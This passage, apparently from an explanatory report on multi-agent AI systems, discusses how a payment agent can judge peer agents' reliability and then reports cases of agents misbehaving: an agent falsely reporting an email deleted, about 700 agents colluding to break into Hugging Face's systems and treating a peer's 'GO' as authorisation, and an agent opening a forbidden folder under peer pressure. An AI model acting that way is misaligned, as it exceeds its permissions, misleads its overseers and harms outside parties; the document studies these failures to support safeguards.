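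Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Context Learning* that a peer's past reliability is often easier to judge than an answer the receiver can't verify. For example, if the receiver knows that this peer got 19 of its last 20 answers right, it can use that record as a prior. If it then finds evidence about this particular bill, such as an order for the same amount, it should update the prior as described earlier.

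### What a useful record contains

A score such as "95% reliable" means little to a receiver that doesn't know which cases it is based on, so the paying agent should store every settled case as a separate entry.

| Field | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Handwritten bill, under 100 euros | A peer can be good at one kind of task and bad at another |
| Outcome | Reader: 30 euros; correct: 30 euros | Accuracy depends on results, not on completed tasks |
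| Who verified it | Supplier, by phone | Agreement from another model may be a shared error |
| Model version | 2.3, or "not disclosed" | Results from an old version may not apply to a new one |

*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) notes that the reliability of language-model agents depends heavily on context. Suppose a peer read 95 of 100 invoices correctly, including all 90 printed ones but only 5 of the 10 handwritten ones. For a new handwritten invoice, the relevant record is 5 out of 10. Splitting the record further, by supplier or month, would leave too few cases in each part, so an agent judging the peer's answer should split it only by features likely to affect accuracy.

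A peer's role can help the agent choose whom to ask and which part of the record to check. The label "invoice specialist" describes the job someone gave the peer, not how well it does that job. Unless results support the label, it should add very little to the agent's estimate, although such titles did influence models in the experiments described earlier.

Other people's ratings are weaker evidence about a peer than the receiver's own record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard with a registry where users can post and retrieve feedback on agents. It also describes marketplaces where customers rate agents. Those customers may have used the agent for different work, and they may not have checked its answers. Good ratings are a reason to test a peer on a few cases with known answers.

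### A cautious estimate

A common way to turn a record into a probability is the Beta reputation formula. If the receiver has verified g right answers and b wrong ones, then

estimated accuracy = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

The formula treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first result, so a new peer starts at 0.5. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses it for agents that negotiate with one another. The language model only counts good and bad events in the transcript, and ordinary code computes the score, which the agent reads through a read-only tool. A persuasive peer could still influence what the model counts.

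After only three right answers, the estimate is already 0.8, which is too high for a decision about a large payment. A more cautious figure is the accuracy that the peer has a 95% probability of exceeding, given the same record and starting assumption.

| Verified record | Estimated accuracy | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 right, 0 wrong | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 7 right, 3 wrong | 0.67 | 0.44 |
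| 10 right, 0 wrong | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 10 right, 1 wrong | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 70 right, 30 wrong | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 113 right, 0 wrong | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The estimated accuracy is good enough for choosing between two peers or filing a document. For payments, the agent should use the cautious figure, which again takes about 113 right answers in a row to reach the threshold for paying without a check. As with corrected confidence, both figures are reliable only if the past cases are similar to the new one and were sampled fairly.

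### Epistemic Context Learning

A receiver may have only a transcript of past questions and answers that doesn't show which answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues studied whether a language model can work out from such a transcript which peer to trust. They first gave small models five past questions with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models then saw a new question and both peers' answers to it. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and rewarded only correct final answers.

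With this training, Qwen 2.5-3B got 73.0% of a set of mathematics problems right, compared with 64.9% when trained and tested without peers. To test whether it used the history, the researchers swapped the peers' reliability at test time, so that the peer with the perfect record answered wrongly and the other answered correctly. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly, but Qwen fell only to 62.2%, and Llama 3.2-3B rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. Both had apparently learned to choose the more plausible of the two new answers and mostly ignored the history.

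In another test, where both peers answered the new question wrong, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. These percentages would fit a test set of 37 problems, which would mean Qwen went from 27 right answers to 2. It had probably learned to choose one of the peers' answers, because one of them was always right in training. When the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 48.7%.

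Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) is the researchers' remedy. It splits the work into two steps:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It can't see the new question, so the new answers can't influence its judgement of the peers.
2. The model sees the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer the history itself. It then gives its own answer.

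In one version of ECL, the model must also name the most reliable peer at the end of the first step. During training, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the right peer and 0 otherwise, and a separate reward for a correct answer in the second step. When the peers gave only their answers, this version solved 81.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 75.7% for the two-step method trained only on final answers. On programming problems, the figures were 89.2% and 77.0%. Adding the same reward to one-step training lowered accuracy in mathematics from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of the history.

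The main experiments used four peers. In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. In the natural setting, the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the peers gave answers without reasoning. Only Qwen had extra training.

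| Model | Alone | Adversarial peers, no history | Adversarial peers, ECL | Natural peers, no history | Natural peers, ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 85.6% |

The large gains came in the adversarial setting, where one peer's answer was always right. With natural peers, most differences amount to one to three questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models gained little there because their knowledge largely overlapped with the strongest peer's.

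### What the history leaves out

Zhou and colleagues gave the models a history of each question, its options and every peer's choice, but didn't mark the right answers. The model therefore has to judge the peers' past answers from its own knowledge, so ECL works best on subjects where the model needs the least help. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 97% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 98%. On the harder science questions of GPQA, Gemini was still right 93% of the time, but Qwen fell to 53%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paying agent can avoid this problem by storing verified outcomes.

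Peers that are always right or always wrong also make the task unusually easy, because a receiver that knows the answer to just one past question can identify the reliable peer. If one peer were instead right 80% of the time and another 60%, the better peer would have the better record over five questions only 64% of the time, even with every outcome verified. The two would tie 21% of the time, and the weaker peer would be ahead 14% of the time.

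Relying on the history can also lower a model's accuracy sharply when a trusted peer starts giving wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the swap with the four adversarial peers, Gemini 3 Flash with ECL fell from 97.8% to 66.7% on MMLU-Pro, well below the 85.6% it scored alone. In the version of ECL that didn't have to name a peer, Gemini fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini fell less, from 87.8% to 78.9%. Zhou and colleagues see the drop as proof that the models now used the record.

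The researchers partly repaired this by also giving the second step an answer the model had worked out separately from its peers. When all four peers were wrong on GPQA, this raised accuracy from 35% to 55% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45% to 65% for DeepSeek V3.2. These results, from 40 questions, support the earlier suggestion that a receiver should store its own answer before it reads a peer's. But Gemini alone got 90% of the same questions right, so the change recovered less than half of its lost accuracy.

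### Consulting the right peer may not be enough

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested records that ordinary software kept from verified results. Six agents answered questions that required two passages of text. Each agent had one passage, but only two of the six passages were relevant, and the agents didn't know who held them. Before an agent revised its answer, the software chose one peer's answer for it to read. The software learned from the reference answers which choices had led to good revisions.

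After 40 questions, the researchers saved these records and used them for 40 new questions, with the same two agents holding the relevant passages. Compared with a fresh start, the saved records increased the share of choices that went to another agent with a relevant passage, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. The final answers did not clearly improve. Their score for word overlap with the correct answer changed by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and neither change was reliably different from zero.

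A track record can help an agent choose a better peer without improving the result, because the chosen peer may have a useful document and still answer badly, or the agent may fail to use a good answer. The paying agent should therefore measure how often the reader is right and also whether its own final amounts become more accurate when it consults the reader.

### Group labels

Language models also respond to facts about a peer that are unrelated to its track record. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer and colleagues tested whether 12 open-weight models were more likely to follow seven peers that gave wrong answers when the model and its peers belonged to the same group. The nine multiple-choice tasks included line-length comparisons, factual questions and logic puzzles, and the researchers counted only questions the model had answered correctly on its own.

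The model adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when its peers were unlabelled, 16.7% when they belonged to its own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. These are averages over three pairs of groups: AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, and two meaningless teams called Blue and Green. The meaningless teams produced the widest gap, at 16.4% for the model's own team and 4.2% for the other.

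A correct dissenter sometimes made things worse. The researchers replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a peer that gave the right answer.

| Group of the wrong peers | No dissenter | Dissenter from the model's group | Dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When most peers came from the model's own group and gave a wrong answer, a correct peer from outside the group made the model more likely to adopt that wrong answer. A dissenter from the same group as the wrong peers made no significant difference. When peers had no labels, one correct dissenter had no clear effect on average, though the larger models followed the wrong peers slightly less often.

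The evidence on shared errors would justify giving less weight to peers from the same family, but the models favoured them. They adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from their own family and 6.9% of the time when it came from GPT models.

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the group effect. The rates were then 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for outsiders, and neither differed significantly on average from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers. An agent that skips reasoning to save money may therefore become more sensitive to labels.

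Safety labels had a stronger effect than group membership. They raised conformity even when the model's own status was not stated. When the researchers told the model that it had the same safety credential as the peers that answered wrongly, conformity reached 23.5%. Adding a peer that answered correctly but lacked the credential raised it to 35.8%.

As in the other experiments with scripted peers, the percentages may not apply to larger models or real exchanges, but they are a good reason to leave irrelevant labels out of the prompt. The software that manages the agent can record a peer's identity and show the model only the answer and the relevant score.

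### Rapport is not a record

A friendly exchange can also increase a peer's influence. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In some, the copies first exchanged a few messages to build rapport. In others, the researchers supplied a friendly script or told one copy that it had a long working relationship with the other.

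They then measured trust with an 18-question survey, with games in which one copy could invest money with the other, and by having one copy argue against the other's usual answer to a disputed question. The arguments stayed the same, but every method of building trust made them significantly more persuasive, even though nothing had shown the other copy to be any more accurate.

Across the different ways of building trust, higher scores on one of the three measures went with little change, or even lower scores, on another. A developer therefore can't find out how much the paying agent relies on the invoice reader by asking the agent. A better test is to replace some of the reader's answers with wrong ones and count how many of those the agent accepts.

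### How a good record can mislead

A new type of task is the simplest case. Reading 90 printed invoices correctly is weak evidence that the reader can handle handwritten ones, and even weaker evidence that it can interpret a contract. The agent should start again from the cautious estimate, perhaps after giving the peer a few cases with known answers.

A receiver can allow for silent model updates by giving recent results more weight. Both *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* and *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) discount older results. One way to do this is for the receiver to multiply its counts of the peer's right and wrong answers by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.98, before adding each new result. Suppose a peer gives 500 right answers and then, after an update, only wrong ones. The peer's estimated accuracy falls below 0.7 after 18 errors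 with this discount, compared with 214 without it.

The discount also limits how much the agent can learn from a record. With a discount factor of 0.98, even a long record counts for at most 50 results, so the cautious figure can't rise above about 0.94. That means the agent could never rely on the record alone to pay a large invoice without a check. If the provider discloses each new version, the agent can instead keep a full, undiscounted record for the current one.

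In the closest test of such a change, Chu and colleagues moved the relevant passages to two other agents after the software had built its records. With Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of the saved records on the final score was 1.4 points worse than when the passages stayed with the same agents. The uncertainty ranged from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better, so the result is inconclusive. The software also kept learning from reference answers after the change, which a receiver that rarely verifies answers could not do.

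Anyone who can write to the agent can begin a message with "from the invoice reader" and may then benefit from the invoice reader's track record. Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticated communication, which the software around the model has to provide. For example, a digital signature lets the agent's software confirm that the sender holds the invoice reader's secret key. The signature doesn't show that the sender still runs the same model or that its answer is right.

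A peer can also escape a bad record by returning under a new name. A peer with two right answers and eight wrong ones has an estimated accuracy of 0.25, but a new name would raise it to 0.5. The cautious figure is 0.08 for the old record and 0.05 for a new name, so a peer judged by that figure gains nothing by changing its name.

The hardest case is a peer that stays reliable until the stakes rise. Suppose a dishonest peer reports 500 small invoices correctly and then gives a false amount of 40,000 euros. By then, the agent's cautious estimate of the peer's reliability is 0.99, high enough for the agent to pay without checking. Giving older results less weight doesn't help, because the recent results were correct too.

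Zhang and colleagues tested a defence against several attacks, including one in which peers behave well first and attack later. In their system, a peer's influence depends on its record and on an assessment of its current answer, and the system limits the combined influence of copies of one model. In mathematics debates, it averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. The system assesses answers partly by whether other peers agree and partly with a small language model, and it uses the same assessments to update the records. An error that most peers share could therefore improve their records.

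The paying agent can also keep separate records for small and large invoices and verify every amount larger than those it has already checked. A dishonest reader would then have to report many large invoices correctly before the agent relied on it for one. Even so, the agent should cap what it pays unchecked at an amount the company can afford to lose, because a perfect record doesn't rule out a first false answer.

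## When trust in another model becomes a safety failure

Suppose the paying agent takes all these precautions and still accepts the reader's figure of 4,200 euros for an invoice on which the company owes 2,400. If the agent only enters the figure in a cash forecast, someone will probably correct it next month. If it sends 4,200 euros to a fraudster's account, the company may never get the money back.

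Both cases start from the same false belief, but only the payment is a safety failure. A safety failure occurs when a system causes serious harm that nobody stops in time, or when it acts beyond what its principals allow.

### How a wrong amount becomes a harmful payment

The harm depends first on what the agent does with the amount. An instant transfer leaves no time to find the error, while the accounts department can still cancel a payment scheduled for the next morning. If a wrong payment costs 199 units instead of 19, the threshold rule used earlier requires the agent to be 99.5% sure instead of 95%. Small errors can also add up. An agent that overpays 2,000 invoices by 30 euros each loses 60,000 euros, perhaps before anyone looks at the monthly accounts.

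A wrong amount is also more dangerous when nothing independent checks it before the agent pays. Suppose the model that reads the invoices gets 10 out of 100 wrong. Without a check, the agent makes 10 wrong payments. If a second system compares each amount with the delivery note and catches 80% of the errors, the agent makes only 2.

The check is much weaker if the checker makes the same mistakes as the reader. Suppose the second system reads the same scans and repeats 6 of the reader's 10 errors, for example because it also picks last year's total, which is printed in bold. If it catches 80% of the other 4, the agent still makes about 7 wrong payments. Each now has an approval on record, which may discourage anyone from looking again.

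Finally, the agent may take a peer's claim as permission. Suppose the invoice is above the agent's spending limit of 3,000 euros, and the reader adds that the finance manager has approved it. Even if that is true, the agent has to check for the approval in the company's records. If it accepts the reader's word instead, it exceeds its permission even if the company loses nothing, and any peer can get it to ignore the limit by claiming approval.

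### How errors accumulate

Suppose the company now uses a chain of five agents to extract the amount, identify the supplier, convert the currency, assign the cost to a budget and prepare the payment. Each is right 90% of the time if its input is right. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all five agents are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so about 41 of 100 invoices contain at least one error. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each agent would have to be right 99% of the time.

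The table shows what the two checkers described above would achieve in this chain, assuming that someone repairs every error they catch.

| Check | Each step right | Final result right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| After each step, by a system that shares 60% of the errors | 93% | 70% |
| After each step, by an independent system | 98% | 90% |
| Once at the end, by an independent system | 90% | 92% |

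A single check at the end does slightly better than five checks along the way, because every error has to get past it, whichever agent made the error. But a final check comes too late if an earlier agent has already acted, and it doesn't show which of the five agents went wrong. Catching 80% of errors may also be harder in a finished payment than in a single step.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking components can't replace checking the whole system, because components can interact badly even when each works as designed. For example, one agent might report amounts with tax while the budget agent expects them without tax. Each agent would pass its own test, but the budget would be wrong.

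The 59% figure is only an illustration. The chain would be right 90% of the time if all five agents failed on the same badly scanned invoices, and 50% of the time if no two of them ever failed on the same invoice. Some errors also do no damage, such as a wrong street address passed to an agent that needs only the account number. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors in both successful and failed runs, and distinguishes errors that other agents absorb from those that spread.

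Uncertainty can also get lost as agents pass answers along a chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. This is a single case, but the mechanism is general. If one agent reads a figure as 4,200 with a confidence of 0.6, and the next passes on only the figure, the last agent has no reason to doubt it.

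### Missing and faulty checks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures in systems where several language models work together. It has 14 types in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Cemri and colleagues developed it with expert annotators from 150 records of these systems running. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports the annotators' agreement as κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled 1,642 records from seven software frameworks.

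*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies 23.5% of failures as verification failures in its breakdown by MAST category. In 9.1% of failures, an agent checked a wrong result and approved it. In 8.2% the check was missing or incomplete, and in 6.2% an agent stopped before the task was finished. Faulty checks were at least as common as missing ones, so adding a checker does not guarantee improvement. The paper also found that verification failures strongly predict failure of the whole task.

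System design accounts for 44.2%, nearly twice as much as verification. Better checks would not fix an unclear task description. But verification's share probably understates what checks could prevent, because a good final check can also catch errors with other causes.

The percentages depend heavily on how failures are counted. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST to conversations between small open-weight models and found a verification or termination failure in 58.8% of them. That figure is a share of conversations, each of which can contain several failures, whereas the 23.5% is a share of failures. Training the models to handle information better reduced the 58.8% only to 53.5%.

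MAST also lacks categories for about two thirds of the failures that *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected from the research literature and GitHub. Cemri and colleagues studied older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and current ones may check their work better.

The systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace, but an invoice reader run by another company shares neither with the paying agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents that work for different principals and keep their information private. One type is "filing on unchecked corroboration", which the paper describes as a sharper form of MAST's missing verification. The paying agent would commit this failure if it recorded 4,200 as "confirmed by two systems" without finding out that the second had copied the first. Another is "detection without consequence",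 in which a check finds the problem but nothing changes.

### False reports of finished work

A peer can also be wrong about what it has done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two weeks in February 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so their results don't show how often such failures happen.

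In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a fictional password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email setup. It reported that the password was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox.

Ash later posted an account of the episode on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. By the next day, an agent outside the laboratory had put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted" the password. That agent had apparently believed the post. It repeated the false claim that the information was gone and treated an action the researcher had requested as theft.

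In another case, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to publish its source code for comparison. Ash worked out exactly what was happening but did not intervene, so its diagnosis had no effect on what Flux did. Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

A third experiment had Ash and Flux answer each other's messages. They continued for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol nobody had requested. Each reply prompted the other agent to write again, and neither had been told when to stop.

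An agent that makes payments could easily lose a company money by trusting another agent's report. Suppose a banking agent reports that it has cancelled a wrong payment of 4,200, and the paying agent sends the correct 2,400 without checking the account. If the cancellation failed, the company has paid 6,600. Like any other claim, a report that an action succeeded can be wrong, so the paying agent should check it against the bank's own record.

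### Peers' conduct as a reason to continue

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately began exchanging messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By agreement with OpenAI, METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

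Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the other agents' participation could not show that anyone with authority had allowed the attack.

Another agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, and paused. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent called the message an authorisation and went ahead. Some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. METR found one that apparently acted on a signed message without verifying the signature, though even a valid signature would not have made a peer's message an authorisation.

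The agents had other reasons for joining, however. METR used AI systems to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. 97 were classified as seeking information about the software that scored their tests, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The classifications, which METR had no time to inspect closely, suggest that most agents already had a goal of their own, and that the group gave them the means to pursue it and sometimes an excuse for doing so.

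Some agents refused to take part. In one exchange, an agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents' checks on each other stopped this one tactic, but the attack continued. METR concluded that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

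The incident mostly involved an unusually persistent internal model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An ordinary office agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way, though it may be open to the same kind of influence.

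Check Point, a security company, tried to isolate that influence in an experiment. The company sells products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results. Laurmaa reports in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that the company put an agent on a simulated finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent needed a file from that folder to finish its report. The correct response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read messages that the researchers had written for ten simulated teammates.

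| Series | What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| First | No pressure | 33% |
| First | Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| First | Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% |
| First | Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| First | One teammate promised to comply, then opened the folder | 48% |
| Main | No teammate changed course | 44% |
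| Main | Four changed course | 74% |
| Main | Eight changed course | 98% |

The agent became more likely to break the rule after watching teammates abandon it, but more likely to obey it when they argued directly for breaking it. Laurmaa suggests that a teammate who changes course seems to have learned something new, whereas one who argues for breaking a rule is easy to recognise as applying pressure. If so, the agent was partly treating its teammates' conduct as evidence, as models do with peers' answers, even though only the principals who set the rule could lift it.

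The effect probably won't be the same size in other models or scenarios. Check Point tested one unnamed model in one scenario, which it had tuned so that the agent would start out undecided. When the agent explained a violation at all, it cited an unverified message that the restriction was no longer in force. When eight teammates then opened the folder, the agent may have taken that as confirmation of the message.

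The agent committed more than 400 violations after a teammate had changed course. It never named a teammate as its reason, and in about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often fail to acknowledge their peers' influence. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found that models may also accept a request from a peer agent that they would refuse from a person.

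OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That should help with messages such as "GO", but it may help less with the influence that Check Point measured, because those teammates gave no instructions.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to verify the amount with something the reader didn't produce. If the reader gets 10 of the 100 invoices wrong and, as before, a check costs 0.5 units and a wrong payment costs 19, checking all 100 costs 50 units. The independent checker stops 8 wrong payments and saves 152 units. The checker that shares 6 of the reader's errors stops about 3 and saves about 61 units, hardly more than the 50 spent on checking.

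Checks also stop correct payments. Suppose the independent checker wrongly flags 5% of right amounts. The table shows its alerts for 1,000 invoices.

| Reader's error rate | Wrong amounts flagged | Right amounts flagged | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 86% |

As the reader improves, nearly all the alerts become false alarms, and the people who get them have good reason to stop reviewing them carefully. A developer should then keep the check for payments where an error would be expensive.

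Recorded sources make it possible to tell a check from a repetition. The paying agent can attach a short history to each amount.

| Entry | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Invoice, page 1, line 14 | An amount that nobody can trace |
| Stated confidence | 0.6, from the reader | Doubt that disappears along the chain |
| Verified by | Supplier, by phone | A claimed check that never took place |
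| Repeated by | Budget agent | A copy that counts as a second opinion |
| Permission | Approval record of the finance manager | A peer's claim that counts as approval |

Such a record takes up space in every prompt, and another company's agent may be unable to share its documents. The record can also contain false entries. The software around the agents should therefore write the verification and permission entries, so that a peer can't add them in its reply.

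Limits on what agents can do still help when every check has failed. The company could cap unchecked payments at 500 euros each and 5,000 a day. Even if all the agents then make the same mistake on the same day, the company sends at most 5,000 euros before someone looks at the accounts. It could also delay the first payment to any new bank account by a day, though some suppliers would then wait longer for their money.

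Payment software should enforce limits, because an agent may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. Laurmaa recommends the same for access rules, and the advice is sound even though Check Point sells such controls. OpenAI's agents got past technical barriers, however, so OpenAI also uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning. This monitoring was not running on the tests in question, but OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Check Point's agent usually gave no reason for breaking the rule, so monitors should also watch actions, and logs should preserve the messages an agent read before it acted.

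Agents have to refer some decisions to a person. In the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. Some reported problems to the other agents instead, as if the group were in charge. Agents need a person they can reach and instructions to contact that person.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. For the paying agent, "held, amount unresolved" should count as a proper result. If the company using the agent measures it only by the number of invoices paid, the agent has a reason to accept any figure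 that lets it finish.

Human reviewers have limited time. At three minutes per case, reviewing 200 invoices a day takes ten hours, while reviewing only the 20 largest or most doubtful takes one. Those 20 reviews are worthwhile only if the reviewer sees the disagreement. Someone who sees "reader 4,200, ledger 2,400, no approval on file" can make an informed decision, but someone who sees only "4,200, please confirm" may approve it without checking. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreement and using human review in high-risk settings, and warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

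The person must also be able to stop the system. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised messages in late May, weeks before the attack, but the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not know about them. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its response to the incident has been expensive and has delayed its research.

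### The objection that distrust defeats cooperation

Checking the reader's answer often takes much less work than producing it. Finding the total on a long, badly scanned invoice may be difficult, but once the reader has pointed to the line, another system can look at that line and add up the items. Where checking takes as much work as the reading itself, the company could do without the reader and have the paying agent do the work.

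Cooperation between agents also has benefits. METR judged that the agents in the July incident together achieved results that single agents of similar ability probably would not have, even over long runs. Dividing work and sharing discoveries this way would be valuable in a legitimate project. OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself and continues to deploy systems in which agents work together on one task.

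An agent that ignored its peers completely would also miss their warnings. The agent that wanted to email the dataset's owner gave up the plan because a peer objected. It might have sent the email if it had trusted no other agent.

The paying agent can treat a peer's warning differently from a peer's encouragement. If another agent writes "stop, this account number has changed", holding the payment causes only a short delay, so the paying agent can do so before verifying the message. If the other agent writes "go ahead, the new account is fine", a false message could lose the company the whole amount, so the paying agent needs proof from the supplier and, above its limit, permission from the company. A dishonest peer could abuse this policy by objecting to every payment. The paying agent should therefore hold a payment only until a person has reviewed the warning, and add each false alarm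 to that peer's record.
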